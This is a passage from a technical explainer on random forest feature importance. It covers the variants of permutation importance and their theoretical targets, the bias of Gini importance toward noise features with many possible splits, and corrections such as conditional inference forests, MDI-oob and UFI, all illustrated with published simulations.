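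The single-case score, also called local importance, is the increase in one observation's error rate after the shuffle, measured over all the trees for which that observation is out of bag. In an example from Cutler's slides, 10% of the trees misclassify a case. Shuffling the first feature raises this to 11%, and shuffling the last raises it to 35%, so the features score 0.01 and 0.25 for this case. Single-case scores can reveal features that matter only in part of the data. In another of Cutler's examples, a tree built on blood measurements uses alkaline phosphate only when protein is at an intermediate level. Averaging the single-case scores over all observations gives nearly the same result as the per-tree formula, but the weights differ slightly because trees have different numbers of out-of-bag observations.

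The scaled score divides the raw score by its estimated standard error:

$$z_j=\frac{\mathrm{PI}(X_j)}{s_j/\sqrt{T}}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the $T$ per-tree differences. Suppose half of the trees in a forest of 500 have a difference of 0.375 and half have 0. The raw score is 0.1875, the standard deviation is also 0.1875, and the scaled score is $\sqrt{500}$, or 22.4. With 2,000 trees the raw score would be the same and the scaled score would be 44.7. The scaled score looks like a test statistic but fails as one, partly because anyone can enlarge it by growing more trees.

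Scaling can also change the ranking. A feature with a modest effect in every tree can overtake one with a large effect in some trees and none in others. The R package randomForest returns scaled scores unless the user sets `scale = FALSE`. Bénard and colleagues call scaling questionable, because a feature with no influence has a standard deviation close to zero and could therefore get a high scaled score. For most purposes the raw score seems safer, since it is simply the average rise in a tree's error.

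### Scoring on other data

The scikit-learn function `permutation_importance` uses whatever data the user supplies, not the out-of-bag observations. It shuffles one column at a time and measures how far the fitted model's score falls. By default it shuffles each column five times and averages the results. The default score is accuracy for classifiers and $R^2$ for regression models, so regression importances are falls in $R^2$, not rises in squared error.

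Bénard and colleagues classify this as a test-set method, but the function also accepts training data. A forest of fully grown trees predicts its training data almost perfectly, partly by memorising noise. Shuffling a noise feature that the trees have split on therefore lowers accuracy, and there are few errors that the shuffling could correct by chance. As a result, the noise feature gets a positive score, much as it does with Gini importance.

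| Version | Predictions compared | Data | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-tree | Each tree's own | Out-of-bag | randomForest, ranger, randomForestSRC |
| Forest-level | Combined over out-of-bag trees | Out-of-bag | randomForestSRC |
| Supplied-data | Combined over all trees | Chosen by the user | scikit-learn, randomForestSRC |

The R package randomForestSRC offers all three. Bénard and colleagues prefer the out-of-bag versions because setting aside a test set leaves less data for training. They also prove that, for a fixed sample size, the gap between the expected out-of-bag error and the expected error of an ordinary forest shrinks in proportion to one over the number of trees. Held-out data, however, can be used with any model. Some newer software provides both options, including the package that Bladt and Lemvig (2026) describe in *Random Jump Forests* for multi-state models, which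 can represent a patient's course from transplant to relapse or death.

### Twice the variance

In regression, permutation importance has a simple target when the features' effects are additive. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derive it by replacing the forest with the true regression function $m$. Let $Y=m(X)+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero given the features. Let $X^{(j)}$ be the feature vector with $X_j$ replaced by $X_j'$, an independent draw from the same distribution. The population version of the score is

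$$\mathrm{PI}^*(X_j)=E\left[\left(Y-m(X^{(j)})\right)^2\right]-E\left[\left(Y-m(X)\right)^2\right].$$

The second term is just $E[\varepsilon^2]$. In the first, $Y-m(X^{(j)})$ equals $\varepsilon$ plus $m(X)-m(X^{(j)})$. Squaring this sum gives $\varepsilon^2$, which cancels the second term, and a cross term whose mean is zero. This leaves

$$\mathrm{PI}^*(X_j)=E\left[\left(m(X)-m(X^{(j)})\right)^2\right].$$

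If $m$ is a sum of separate functions $m_k(X_k)$, every component except the $j$-th is the same in both terms and drops out:

$$\mathrm{PI}^*(X_j)=E\left[\left(m_j(X_j)-m_j(X_j')\right)^2\right]=2\,\mathrm{Var}[m_j(X_j)].$$

The last step holds because the expected squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance. For $Y=3X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$ with features uniform between 0 and 1, the permutation scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1.5 and 0.167, twice the limits of their Gini importance in the same model.

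The factor of two arises because shuffling gives the model a wrong value of $X_j$, so the error includes the spread of $m_j$ at both the true and the shuffled values. If $X_j$ were unknown and could not be inferred from other features, predicting with the mean of $m_j$ would add the variance of $m_j$ only once. Permutation importance therefore overstates how much the error increases without the feature, even in this simplest case.

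Bénard and colleagues show that, among the versions in the table, the per-tree and supplied-data scores tend to twice the variance, while the forest-level out-of-bag score tends to the variance itself. The forest-level limit is smaller because each tree has its own shuffle. An observation gets a different wrong value of $X_j$ in each of its out-of-bag trees, and combining their predictions averages over those values, which is close to using the mean of $m_j$. In scikit-learn, all the trees receive the same wrong value, so combining their predictions does not average over different wrong values. Doubling every feature's score leaves the ranking unchanged. The limits that Bénard and colleagues derive differ only by this factor when the features are independent or do not interact, so the rankings in the limit can differ only when the features are both dependent and interacting.

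The derivation does not assume independent features, although a forest trained on correlated features may divide their effects differently from the true function. It does require additivity. For example, the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips has a variance of 0.25. If a model has learned this rule, replacing one flip with a new one changes the prediction half the time, so each flip scores 0.5. This is twice the variance of the response, which is the score a feature would get if it determined the response alone. Gini importance from totally randomised trees divides the credit for an interaction among the features involved, whereas permutation importance gives each of them full credit. Permutation scores therefore have no fixed total and are not shares of a whole.

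### What holds for independent features

These results describe the true regression function, which a forest only estimates. Gregorutti and colleagues noted in 2013 that it was still unknown whether the score from Breiman's forests converges to its population version. Ramosaj and Pauly (2019) answered part of this question in *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models*. They assume that the features are independent, that trees train on subsamples drawn without replacement, that the regression function is bounded (it need not be additive), and that the forest's predictions converge to that function. Under these assumptions, the per-tree score of an uninformative feature has an expected value of exactly zero at any sample size. For an informative feature, the expected score tends to $\mathrm{PI}^*(X_j)$ as the forest and the sample grow.

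Expanding the squares shows why independence is so useful. If $g(X)$ is a tree's prediction for an out-of-bag observation, the expected rise in its squared error is

$$E\left[g(X^{(j)})^2\right]-E\left[g(X)^2\right]+2E\left[Y g(X)\right]-2E\left[Y g(X^{(j)})\right].$$

If the features are independent, $X^{(j)}$ has the same distribution as $X$, so the first two terms cancel. If $X_j$ is also uninformative, replacing it leaves the joint distribution of features and response unchanged, so the last two terms cancel too. These cancellations hold however badly the tree overfits. For an informative feature, the last two terms remain. They are linear in the tree's predictions, so averaging them over trees gives the same expression for the forest, and it is enough for the forest to be accurate even if its individual trees are not.

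This is an advantage over Gini importance. In Li and Melikechi's example, two features have equal effects and variance 1, but fully grown trees give the continuous feature twice the Gini importance of the two-valued one. The permutation target is 2 for both, and deep trees do not change it as long as the forest's average prediction is close to the true function.

Ramosaj and Pauly assume only that the features are pairwise independent, but their argument requires each feature to be independent of all the others jointly. They also restrict the shuffles to those that move every observation's value to a different row, and warn that software may not follow this restriction. An ordinary shuffle leaves a given value in place with probability 1/n, where n is the number of out-of-bag observations. A row whose value stays in place contributes nothing, so the expected score falls by the same fraction,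 which is an eighth when n is 8 but only about half a percent when n is 184.

Their simulations included a linear model with ten independent features, five with coefficients 2, 4, 2, −3 and 1 and five with no effect. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, the average importance of the features with no effect was close to zero. With 50 observations, however, they were hard to separate from the informative features, especially when the noise variance exceeded the signal variance. With 1,000 observations, the separation was clear and depended much less on the noise variance. When there were more features than observations, the linear model needed about 500 observations for a clear separation.

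Noise features can also outrank weak ones in a particular data set, even though their expected importance is zero. Cutler's slides describe an experiment that adds noise features to standard data sets and counts how many of the $m$ original features stay in the top $m$. Cutler does not state which of the two importance scores produced the ranking. In the breast cancer data, all nine original features stayed in the top nine even with 10,000 noise features added. With 100 noise features, an average of only 3.1 of six stayed in the top six in the liver data, and 10.1 of 24 stayed in the top 24 in the German credit data. Some of the original features may be useless themselves, but with enough noise features, a few of those will also score well above zero by chance.

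Bénard and colleagues later proved that the score itself converges, not just its expected value, even when features are dependent. But their proof requires each tree to approximate the regression function, and the number of leaves to grow more slowly than the subsample size, which excludes fully grown trees. When features are dependent, the limit also includes a term that they consider to have no clear interpretation.

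### Several responses at once

Wang, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Properties of Multivariate Random Forest in Feature Selection*, extend the theory to responses with several components, such as measurements of the shape of a face. Each tree predicts the whole vector, and the score is the rise in the squared distance between the predicted and true vectors:

$$\frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{i\ \text{out of bag}}\left(\left\|Y_i-g(X_i^{(j)})\right\|^2-\left\|Y_i-g(X_i)\right\|^2\right)$$

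where each tree trains on $k$ of the $n$ observations and $X_i^{(j)}$ now has the shuffled value of $X_j$. As before, the forest's score is the average over trees. With one response this reduces to the ordinary per-tree score for regression.

Their theorem concerns screening, in which an analyst keeps every feature that scores above a threshold. Suppose every influential feature has an expected score above a constant $c_0$, and the analyst keeps all features that score above $c_0/2$. Then the probability of keeping every influential feature tends to one. The main step in the proof is to bound the variance of the scores. To be missed, an influential feature must score at least $c_0/2$ below its expected value, and by Chebyshev's inequality this has probability at most $4\,\mathrm{Var}/c_0^2$. The sum of these probabilities over the influential features tends to zero if the variance shrinks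 fast enough.

The theorem, like the result of Bénard and colleagues, concerns the score itself and does not require independent features. Unlike theirs, it lets the number of features grow with the sample size and does not assume that each tree approximates the regression function.

Some of the conditions that Wang and colleagues call mild are demanding. The number of trees must grow faster than $n$, and $k$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. Taken literally, this would mean fewer than about 50 observations per tree in their own data set of 2,342 people, far fewer than in the usual bootstrap sample. The condition on $c_0$ also assumes that the trees find every influential feature, which is much of what one would like to prove. Greedy trees may miss features whose effect is an exclusive-or. A feature that affects only the spread of the response counts as influential in the theorem but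 has a target of zero under squared error. The theorem also doesn't limit how many irrelevant features pass the threshold, and $c_0$ is unknown in practice.

In the simulations, Wang and colleagues therefore used a different selection rule, based on ranks and on the ratios between successive scores. One design had 200 observations, ten responses and 500 features, five of them influential. The average number of top-ranked features required to include all five was 7.3 for the forest, 17.7 for canonical correlation analysis, which tested each feature separately, and 152.9 for the lasso, a penalised linear regression. The forest's selection rule kept all five features in 84% of the data sets, along with a median of about 1% of the noise features. The lasso kept all five in 98%, but also kept more than 75% of the noise features. The comparison somewhat favours forests, because the simulated responses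 came from tree-shaped rules.

The face data had 453,273 genetic markers, too many for the forest to handle directly, so Wang and colleagues first reduced the number with a separate screening step. They considered the lasso a natural choice for this step. The theorem does not guarantee that screening will keep every influential marker.

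## Why noise features with many possible splits score highly

When features are independent, permutation importance gives noise features an average score of zero. Gini importance gives them positive scores that rise with the number of ways a tree can split the feature. In *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, Loecher (2020) trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID, a serial number that differs for every passenger. Gini importance ranked the ID third of the four, ahead of a genuine feature, and shuffling the IDs did not change this. In data on 876 RNA editing sites in a plant, a shuffled copy of one column ranked fourth among 44 features.

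Noise features with many possible splits score highly for two reasons. First, a tree's split search tends to choose features that offer more possible splits, which is called variable selection bias. Second, the algorithm measures each impurity decrease on the same in-bag observations that it used to choose the split. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (Zhou and Hooker, 2019) reports that Breiman and his co-authors had already noticed the preference for features with more splits in their 1984 book on CART.

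### The best of many splits

At each node, the algorithm compares features by their best splits, and it can try many more splits on some features than on others. A binary feature has one possible split. A feature with $k$ unordered categories has $2^{k-1}-1$ possible splits, which is 7 for four categories, 511 for ten and 524,287 for 20. A continuous feature in a node of $n$ observations has $n-1$, one between each pair of neighbouring values.

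A node with two observations of class A and two of class B has a Gini impurity of 0.5. A binary noise feature that takes the value 0 for two of the observations and 1 for the other two separates the classes perfectly with probability 1/3. Otherwise, each child gets one observation of each class and the impurity does not fall. A continuous noise feature puts the observations in random order. With probability 1/3, both class A observations are at one end, and a cut in the middle separates the classes. In every other order, cutting off a single observation at one end still lowers the impurity by 0.167. If a categorical noise feature gives each observation its own category, one of the seven possible splits always separates the classes.

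| Noise feature | Possible splits | Average best decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 0.167 |
| Continuous | 3 | 0.278 |
| Four categories, one observation each | 7 | 0.500 |

Although neither feature is related to the response, the continuous one scores higher than the binary one two times in three and lower only two times in nine.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, compare the split search to multiple testing. Seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive. The seven possible splits of a four-category feature overlap, so their chance is lower, but still well above the 5% for a binary feature.

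The number of possible splits also depends on how the software handles categories. Zhou and Hooker note that randomForest searches every subset of the categories, whereas scikit-learn does not accept unordered categories. Its users must either number the categories, which leaves $k-1$ cut points, or create a 0/1 column for each. HWR Berlin's blog post *Variable Importance in Random Forests*, another analysis of the Titanic data, found that the passenger ID distorted the importance scores even more when treated as a set of categories than as a number.

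Two features with the same number of values can still differ in how many splits they offer in practice. Nembrini, König and Wright note in *The revival of the Gini importance?* that Gini importance also favours genetic markers whose less common variant is relatively frequent. This is probably because many small nodes contain no carrier of a rare variant, and a tree cannot split a node on a feature that is constant within it.

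### Measuring the decrease on the data that chose the split

Even a feature with only one possible split lowers the training impurity by chance. Strobl (2005), in *Statistical Sources of Variable Selection Bias in Classification Tree Algorithms*, calculates by how much. Let $G$ be the true Gini impurity in some region of the data. The impurity calculated from $N$ observations in that region averages only $G(1-1/N)$, so small samples look purer than they are. A split on a noise feature leaves the true impurity at $G$ in both children, but the children are smaller than the parent, and their impurity is therefore underestimated more. The expected decrease is

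$$G\left(1-\frac{1}{N_t}\right)-\frac{N_L}{N_t}\,G\left(1-\frac{1}{N_L}\right)-\frac{N_R}{N_t}\,G\left(1-\frac{1}{N_R}\right)=\frac{G}{N_t}.$$

The expected decrease does not depend on where the split falls. Gini importance multiplies the decrease by the node's share of the data, $N_t/n$, which leaves $G/n$. A split on noise therefore adds the same expected amount to the feature's importance in a node of ten observations as in a node of a thousand, so the feature's total depends on how many such splits the tree makes. Searching for the best split raises the amount each one adds.

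In a regression tree, the variance $V$ takes the place of $G$. Suppose no feature is informative and the tree chooses its splits at random until each of $n$ observations has its own leaf. It makes $n-1$ splits, each adding $V/n$ to the total importance on average, and together they account for the entire expected variance of the sample.

Strobl's formula also explains why trees chose features with more missing values more often in simulations by Kim and Loh, and later by Strobl. Some tree programs evaluate each feature only on the observations where its value is known, so missing values make $N$ smaller and $G/N$ larger. The number of splits alone would predict the opposite preference, because a continuous feature has fewer cut points when many of its values are missing.

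Zhou and Hooker describe the bias as overfitting, as does Loecher. Averaging over trees improves the predictions but cannot cancel the credits for noise splits, because those credits are never negative.

In one of the Titanic trees from HWR Berlin's post, the first split was on ticket class. The tree then split the roughly 500 third-class passengers on passenger ID, separating the five with the lowest numbers from the rest. Splitting on sex would have lowered the impurity about 20 times as much. The post's author found this choice hard to believe, but mtry probably explains it. The forest considered two of the four features at each node, so sex was missing from half of the searches. Ticket class was constant within this node, so whenever the algorithm drew class and ID together, it could only split on ID. When the author added a randomly generated passenger weight, both the weight and the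 ID had negative permutation importance.

Other explanation methods can have the same problem if they explain the trees' fit to the training data. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) cites evidence of a similar bias in SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide each prediction among the features.

### Leaf size

If every leaf must contain at least $m$ observations, a tree has at most $n/m$ leaves and makes fewer than $n/m$ splits. At a credit of about $V/n$ each, splits on noise should add up to roughly $V/m$ at most, before allowing for the search over many splits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, turn this kind of reasoning into a theorem. Let $B(T)$ be the total Gini importance of all noise features in tree $T$, $d$ the maximum depth of the tree and $p$ the number of features. Then for some constant $C$,

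$$E\left[\max_T B(T)\right]\le C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}.$$

The maximum is over all trees with at least $m$ observations per leaf and depth at most $d$, so the bound holds however the algorithm chooses its splits. The theorem assumes that each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and that the response is a bounded function of the informative features plus Gaussian noise. The noise features must be independent of one another and of the informative features, which may be correlated among themselves. The trees must be trained on subsamples drawn without replacement.

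Both causes of the bias appear in the bound. The factor $1/m$ comes from measuring the decrease on small groups of in-bag observations. The factor $d\log(np)$ comes from searching over splits, since every node is a box in the feature space and there are roughly $(np)^d$ possible boxes for a tree of depth $d$. If all features are categorical with a limited number of categories, $\log(np)$ becomes $\log p$, because the number of possible splits no longer grows with the sample size.

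Li and colleagues also prove that the rate $1/m$ cannot be improved. When no feature is informative and $m$ is not too small, some tree gives the noise features an expected total importance of at least $\log p/(Cm)$. But the theorem is useful only for showing how the bias scales, because the constant in their proof is at least 512 when the noise has variance 1. With that constant, the upper bound in the null case exceeds the variance of the response unless the leaves contain thousands of observations.

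They suggest using large leaves or counting only the splits near the root. They expect the bias to be very small when $m$ exceeds about $\sqrt n$. Removing splits can never raise a feature's score, so informative features lose some importance too, but in their simulations these features lost it more slowly than the noise features did.

In a harder test, larger leaves reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations of 50 features, with between 2 and 51 distinct values each, and drew the five informative features from the ten with the fewest values. They then measured how often an informative feature had a higher Gini importance than a noise feature. With leaves as small as one observation, this happened only 12% of the time in classification and 9% in regression, far worse than guessing. With at least 100 observations per leaf, it happened 63% of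 the time in classification and 40% in regression.

### An informative binary feature among four noise features

The best-known demonstration of the bias is the 2007 simulation by Strobl and colleagues. Each data set had 120 observations, a two-class response and five independent features. X1 was continuous, and X2 to X5 had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. No feature affected the response in the null case, and only X2 did in the informative case. Strobl and colleagues simulated each case 1,000 times and computed the scores with randomForest.

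In the null case, all five features should have scored the same. Instead, the continuous feature and those with many categories had much higher Gini importance. In the informative case with the strongest effect, the probability of class 1 was 0.3 for one value of X2 and 0.7 for the other. Despite this large difference, the average Gini importance of X2 was only slightly higher than in the null case, too little to identify X2 as informative. Loecher repeated the simulation with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, and X2 had the lowest average score of the five.

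Much of this failure occurs because a fully grown tree divides a fixed total of importance among its features. The response has a variance of 0.25, of which X2 explains 0.04, or 16%. Suppose a tree splits on X2 at the root, which is the best possible use of it. The tree then keeps splitting until its leaves are pure, and the remaining 84% goes to the four noise features, which average 21% each. Even in this ideal tree, the only informative feature scores below the average noise feature.

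The noise features also made the predictions worse. When the effect of X2 was strongest, the forest misclassified 40% of new observations, whereas someone who knew that effect would misclassify 30%.

More data and shallower trees reduce the bias but do not remove it. Zhou and Hooker simulated 1,000 observations of five similar features and limited the trees to a depth of five. When no feature was related to the response, the continuous feature often scored highest in regression, but the 20-category feature tended to score highest in classification. The difference may come from scikit-learn's default settings. Zhou and Hooker gave each category its own column, so the 20-category feature supplied more than half of all columns. At each node, scikit-learn considers every column for regression but only a random subset for classification, and that subset usually included some of the 20-category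 feature's columns.

They then gradually increased the binary feature's effect on the response. In classification, it ranked first only once its correlation with the response exceeded about 0.2. In regression, where the noise had variance 1, its coefficient had to exceed 0.6, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.29. A binary feature that explained 5% of the variance in a numeric response could therefore still rank below a feature that was pure noise.

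### Permutation importance is centred correctly but varies more

In the same simulations by Strobl and colleagues, the permutation importance of every noise feature averaged close to zero. But the scores varied much more between data sets for some features than for others. They varied most for the 20-category feature, followed by the features with fewer categories and the continuous feature. A noise feature with many categories could therefore get a very high or very low score in a single data set, and sometimes outscored X2.

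| Probability of class 1 for the two values of X2 | X2 ranked first, raw score | X2 ranked first, scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 19.4% | 23.4% |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 41.3% | 49.7% |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 70.1% | 77.0% |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 92.8% | 95.6% |

Picking one of the five features at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the raw score was useless for the weakest effect. Scaling helped a little because it partly evens out the differences in spread.

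The extra variation arises because the split search chooses many-valued features more often and closer to the root, where a shuffle changes the paths of more observations. For a noise feature, this widens the spread of permutation importance without moving the average away from zero. Growing more trees would not remove this variation, as with other variation between samples.

Permutation importance also did poorly in the harder test by Li and colleagues, where it ranked informative features above noise features about half the time. They attribute this to the weak signal. The forests predicted so badly that shuffling an informative column hardly reduced their accuracy.

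### What bootstrapping adds

Strobl and colleagues found that bootstrap sampling is a further source of bias. They used conditional inference forests, which choose the splitting feature by a statistical test that doesn't favor features with many values. Features with more categories still appeared more often in the trees when the trees trained on bootstrap samples, but not when each tree trained on 63.2% of the observations, drawn without replacement.

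To isolate the cause, they tested whether each noise feature was associated with the response, without growing any trees. In the original samples, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. In bootstrap samples from the same data, the p-values shifted towards zero, making independent features look associated with the response. The shift was larger for features with more categories.

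This happens because the original sample always contains some association by chance. The bootstrap treats that sample as the population, so it reproduces the chance association and adds new sampling error of its own. Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014), in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples*, work out the size of the effect for a simple test of a mean. The test statistic $Z$ has variance 1 when there is no effect. Its bootstrap version $Z^*$ is centred on the value of $Z$ in the original sample, so its total variance is

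$$\mathrm{Var}(Z^*)=\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Z^*\mid\text{sample}]\right)+E\left[\mathrm{Var}(Z^*\mid\text{sample})\right]=1+1=2.$$

On a bootstrap sample, a test that should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time rejects it 17% of the time. A larger original sample does not help, because the bootstrap sample grows with it.

The same doubling explains why the number of categories matters. Under independence, the chi-squared statistic for a $k$-category feature and a two-class response averages $k-1$, and in large samples bootstrapping about doubles that average. With two categories, the average rises from 1 to 2, a small change relative to the statistic's usual variation. With 20 categories, it rises from 19 to 38, and the 5% test would reject independence about 72% of the time. *Categorical variables with many categories are preferentially selected* (Rospleszcz, Janitza and Boulesteix,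 2014) reports the same problem outside forests, in regression models chosen on bootstrap samples.

In ordinary forests, the split search causes much more bias than bootstrapping does. When Strobl and colleagues drew the samples for randomForest without replacement, raw permutation importance ranked X2 first in 18.6% of runs for the weakest effect and 91.9% for the strongest, almost the same rates as with bootstrapping.

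### Continuous and categorical features in large samples

Simulations established the bias long before anyone proved that it persists in large samples. Li and Melikechi proved this in September 2026 for data that mix continuous and categorical features. Their first theorem covers the null case, where each feature is independent of the response. In that case, the probability that a tree's root splits on a continuous feature tends to one as the sample grows.

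The proof compares the features' best impurity decreases, multiplied by $n$. For a categorical feature, this quantity stays bounded because the number of possible splits is fixed and each split contributes about $V$ on average. For a continuous feature, it grows without limit as cut points are added, but extremely slowly, on the order of $\log\log n$, which is 1.9 for a thousand observations and 2.6 for a million. In a rough calculation, the best split on a noise feature with 20 equally common categories reaches about $12V$. A continuous feature would need a sample far larger than any real one to reach $12V$. The theorem therefore describes how continuous features compete with binary features much better than how they compete with features that have many categories.

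The second theorem extends the result from the root to whole trees. It assumes that the response is independent of all the features jointly, that tree depth is bounded, and that the algorithm splits only nodes containing at least a fixed share of the whole sample. Under these conditions, the probability of any split on a categorical feature tends to zero, and all the normalised Gini importance goes to the continuous features. The best cut on a continuous noise feature also moves towards one end of its range, cutting off a tiny share of the observations, as the Titanic tree did with five passengers. The theorem does not apply to fully grown trees, where binary features have some chance of being chosen in the smallest nodes.

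This bias does not arise among continuous noise features that are interchangeable in the data. Li and Melikechi prove that each of $p$ such features has an expected normalised importance of $1/p$.

Their last theorem covers informative features. Let $Y=f(X)+g(Z)+\varepsilon$, where $X$ is continuous, $Z$ is binary, $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and all three are independent. The trees are fully grown, and the variance of $g(Z)$ exceeds the largest decrease that any single split on $X$ can achieve in the population. Then, as the sample grows,

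$$\mathrm{Imp}(Z)\to\mathrm{Var}[g(Z)],\qquad \mathrm{Imp}(X)\to\mathrm{Var}[f(X)]+\sigma^2.$$

The condition on $g(Z)$ ensures that the root splits on $Z$, so every later split is on $X$. The earlier example $Y=X+Z+\varepsilon$, with shares of 2/3 for $X$ and 1/3 for $Z$, is a special case because the best split on a normally distributed $X$ explains a variance of 0.64, less than the variance of 1 that $Z$ explains.

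If $X$ has no effect, then $f(X)$ is constant, the theorem's condition holds for any real effect of $Z$, and the importance of $X$ tends to $\sigma^2$. Even with unlimited data, a continuous noise feature therefore outscores an informative binary feature that explains less than half of the variance.

These theorems leave out the bootstrap and the random choice of features at each node, so Li and Melikechi also simulated ordinary scikit-learn forests. Each data set had 200 observations, 25 continuous features and 25 binary features, and five features of each kind were informative. The forests regularly ranked all 25 continuous features above every binary one.

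They first encountered the problem in data on 306 patients with bladder cancer. They were predicting 18-month survival from 425 features: age, 423 continuous microRNA measurements, and cancer stage, which had three levels. Stage is an established predictor of survival, but its median rank by Gini importance over 50 random seeds was 36th, and in a quarter of the runs it ranked 67th or lower.

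## Corrections for the preference for many-valued features

Researchers have tried to correct the preference for many-valued features by changing how a tree chooses the splitting feature, which observations they use to score a split, what baseline they subtract, and which model they score. The most recent proposal changes only the data. Most of these corrections remove much of the preference in simulations, but they differ in how noisy the resulting scores are and in what an analyst has to give up to use them.

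### Choosing the feature by a statistical test

CART chooses the feature and the cut point together, by taking the best of all possible splits. A conditional inference tree chooses them separately. At each node it tests whether each candidate feature is associated with the response, picks the feature with the smallest p-value, and only then searches for the best cut on that feature. The p-value accounts for the number of categories, so having more possible splits does not make a noise feature more likely to be chosen. In a chi-squared test against a two-class response, for example, a binary feature reaches the 5% level with a statistic of 3.8, whereas a 20-category feature needs 30.1.

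Strobl and colleagues tested forests of conditional inference trees, built with the function cforest in the R package party, on their simulation with one informative binary feature, X2, and four noise features. These trees do not use the Gini criterion, so the comparison is between permutation scores. The table shows how often X2 had the highest raw score.

| Probability of class 1 for the two values of X2 | randomForest, bootstrap | cforest, bootstrap | cforest, subsampling |
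|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 19.4% | 32.4% | 37.0% |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 41.3% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 70.1% | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 92.8% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

Subsampling, or drawing without replacement, avoids the bias from bootstrapping. The scores of the noise features varied by about the same amount, whatever their number of categories, only when cforest was used with subsampling. This combination also improved predictions. For the strongest effect, it misclassified 33.8% of new observations, against 40.3% for randomForest. On the plant RNA data the gain was small, with the error rate falling from 29.0% to 27.9%.

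This correction requires the analyst to grow a different and much slower kind of forest and use its permutation importance, so it cannot correct the Gini importance of an existing forest. It also cannot make up for information missing from the sample. For the weakest effect, X2 ranked first in only 37% of data sets.

### Scoring splits on out-of-bag observations

A less drastic correction leaves the forest unchanged and recomputes each impurity decrease on the out-of-bag observations. Done naively, this hardly helps, because a split cannot raise the impurity of any set of observations, including those not used to grow the tree, as long as each child's impurity is measured around its own mean. Loecher shows that a split on noise lowers out-of-bag impurity by $G/N$ on average, where $G$ is the true impurity and $N$ is now the number of out-of-bag observations in the node. This is the small-sample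 effect that Strobl calculated for in-bag data. Using out-of-bag observations removes the advantage of searching for the best split, but many-valued features still get positive credit each time a tree splits on them.

Multiplying each node's out-of-bag impurity by $N/(N-1)$ makes the expected credit zero. However, the resulting score ignores what the tree learned. If 20% of a node's in-bag observations belong to class 1 but 90% of its out-of-bag observations do, the node counts as nearly pure even though the tree's predictions there are badly wrong. The correction also fails in nodes with a single out-of-bag observation, where it divides by zero.

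Li and colleagues instead test the tree's in-bag predictions against the out-of-bag responses. Their score, MDI-oob, credits a split of node $t$ with

$$\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{\substack{i\,\in\, t\\ \text{out of bag}}}\left(\mu_{c(i)}-\mu_t\right)y_i$$

where $n'$ is the tree's number of out-of-bag observations, $\mu_t$ is the in-bag mean response in the node, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the in-bag mean in the child that observation $i$ enters. The same sum over in-bag observations, divided by $n$, gives exactly the ordinary impurity credit, with variance as the impurity.

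Now suppose the split is on a noise feature. The out-of-bag responses then have the same expected mean, $m$, in both children. If shares $w_L$ and $w_R$ of the node's out-of-bag observations go left and right, the expected credit is proportional to

$$m\left[w_L(\mu_L-\mu_t)+w_R(\mu_R-\mu_t)\right].$$

The bracket is exactly zero for the in-bag shares, because $\mu_t$ is the weighted average of the children's means. The out-of-bag shares are usually close to the in-bag shares, so the credit averages about zero.

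Unbiased feature importance (UFI), by Zhou and Hooker, makes this exact. For classification it replaces a node's Gini impurity with

$$1-\sum_k p_k\,p'_k$$

where $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the in-bag and out-of-bag shares of class $k$. This is the chance that a label drawn from the in-bag observations differs from one drawn from the out-of-bag observations. UFI weights the children by their in-bag shares, so a noise feature scores zero on average, provided the response is independent of it in every rectangular region of the feature space. Apart from these weights, UFI and MDI-oob give a split the same credit up to a constant factor, which explains why they perform so similarly.

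A small example shows how the versions differ. A node has two in-bag observations with response 1 and two with response 0, and a split on a noise feature happens to separate them perfectly. Four out-of-bag observations reach the node, and each child receives one with response 1 and one with response 0.

| Credit within the node, using variance | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, in-bag | 0.25 |
| MDI-oob | 0 |
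| Fall in out-of-bag squared error around the in-bag means | −0.25 |

The last version penalises the tree for its overconfident predictions, so noise features get negative scores. Zhou and Hooker consider this an over-correction, so for regression they add the ordinary in-bag decrease back, which gives zero here. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, puts the out-of-bag scores into one family of formulas and identifies MDI-oob with the squared-error version, but the example shows that these two scores are different.

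Li and colleagues ran a hard simulation with 50 features, in which the informative features were among those with the fewest values. The out-of-bag scores were a large improvement there for classification. They also built a more realistic test from 80 measurements at 3,912 regions of the fruit fly genome, generating a response from five randomly chosen features and shuffling the columns of the others. The table shows how often an informative feature outscored a noise feature in forests of fully grown trees, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

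| Score | Simulated, classification | Simulated, regression | Genomic, classification | Genomic, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini importance | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Gini recomputed out of bag | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| UFI | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| cforest | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

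In the simulated regression, where the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal, the corrections improved the feature ranking only from worse than random to random.

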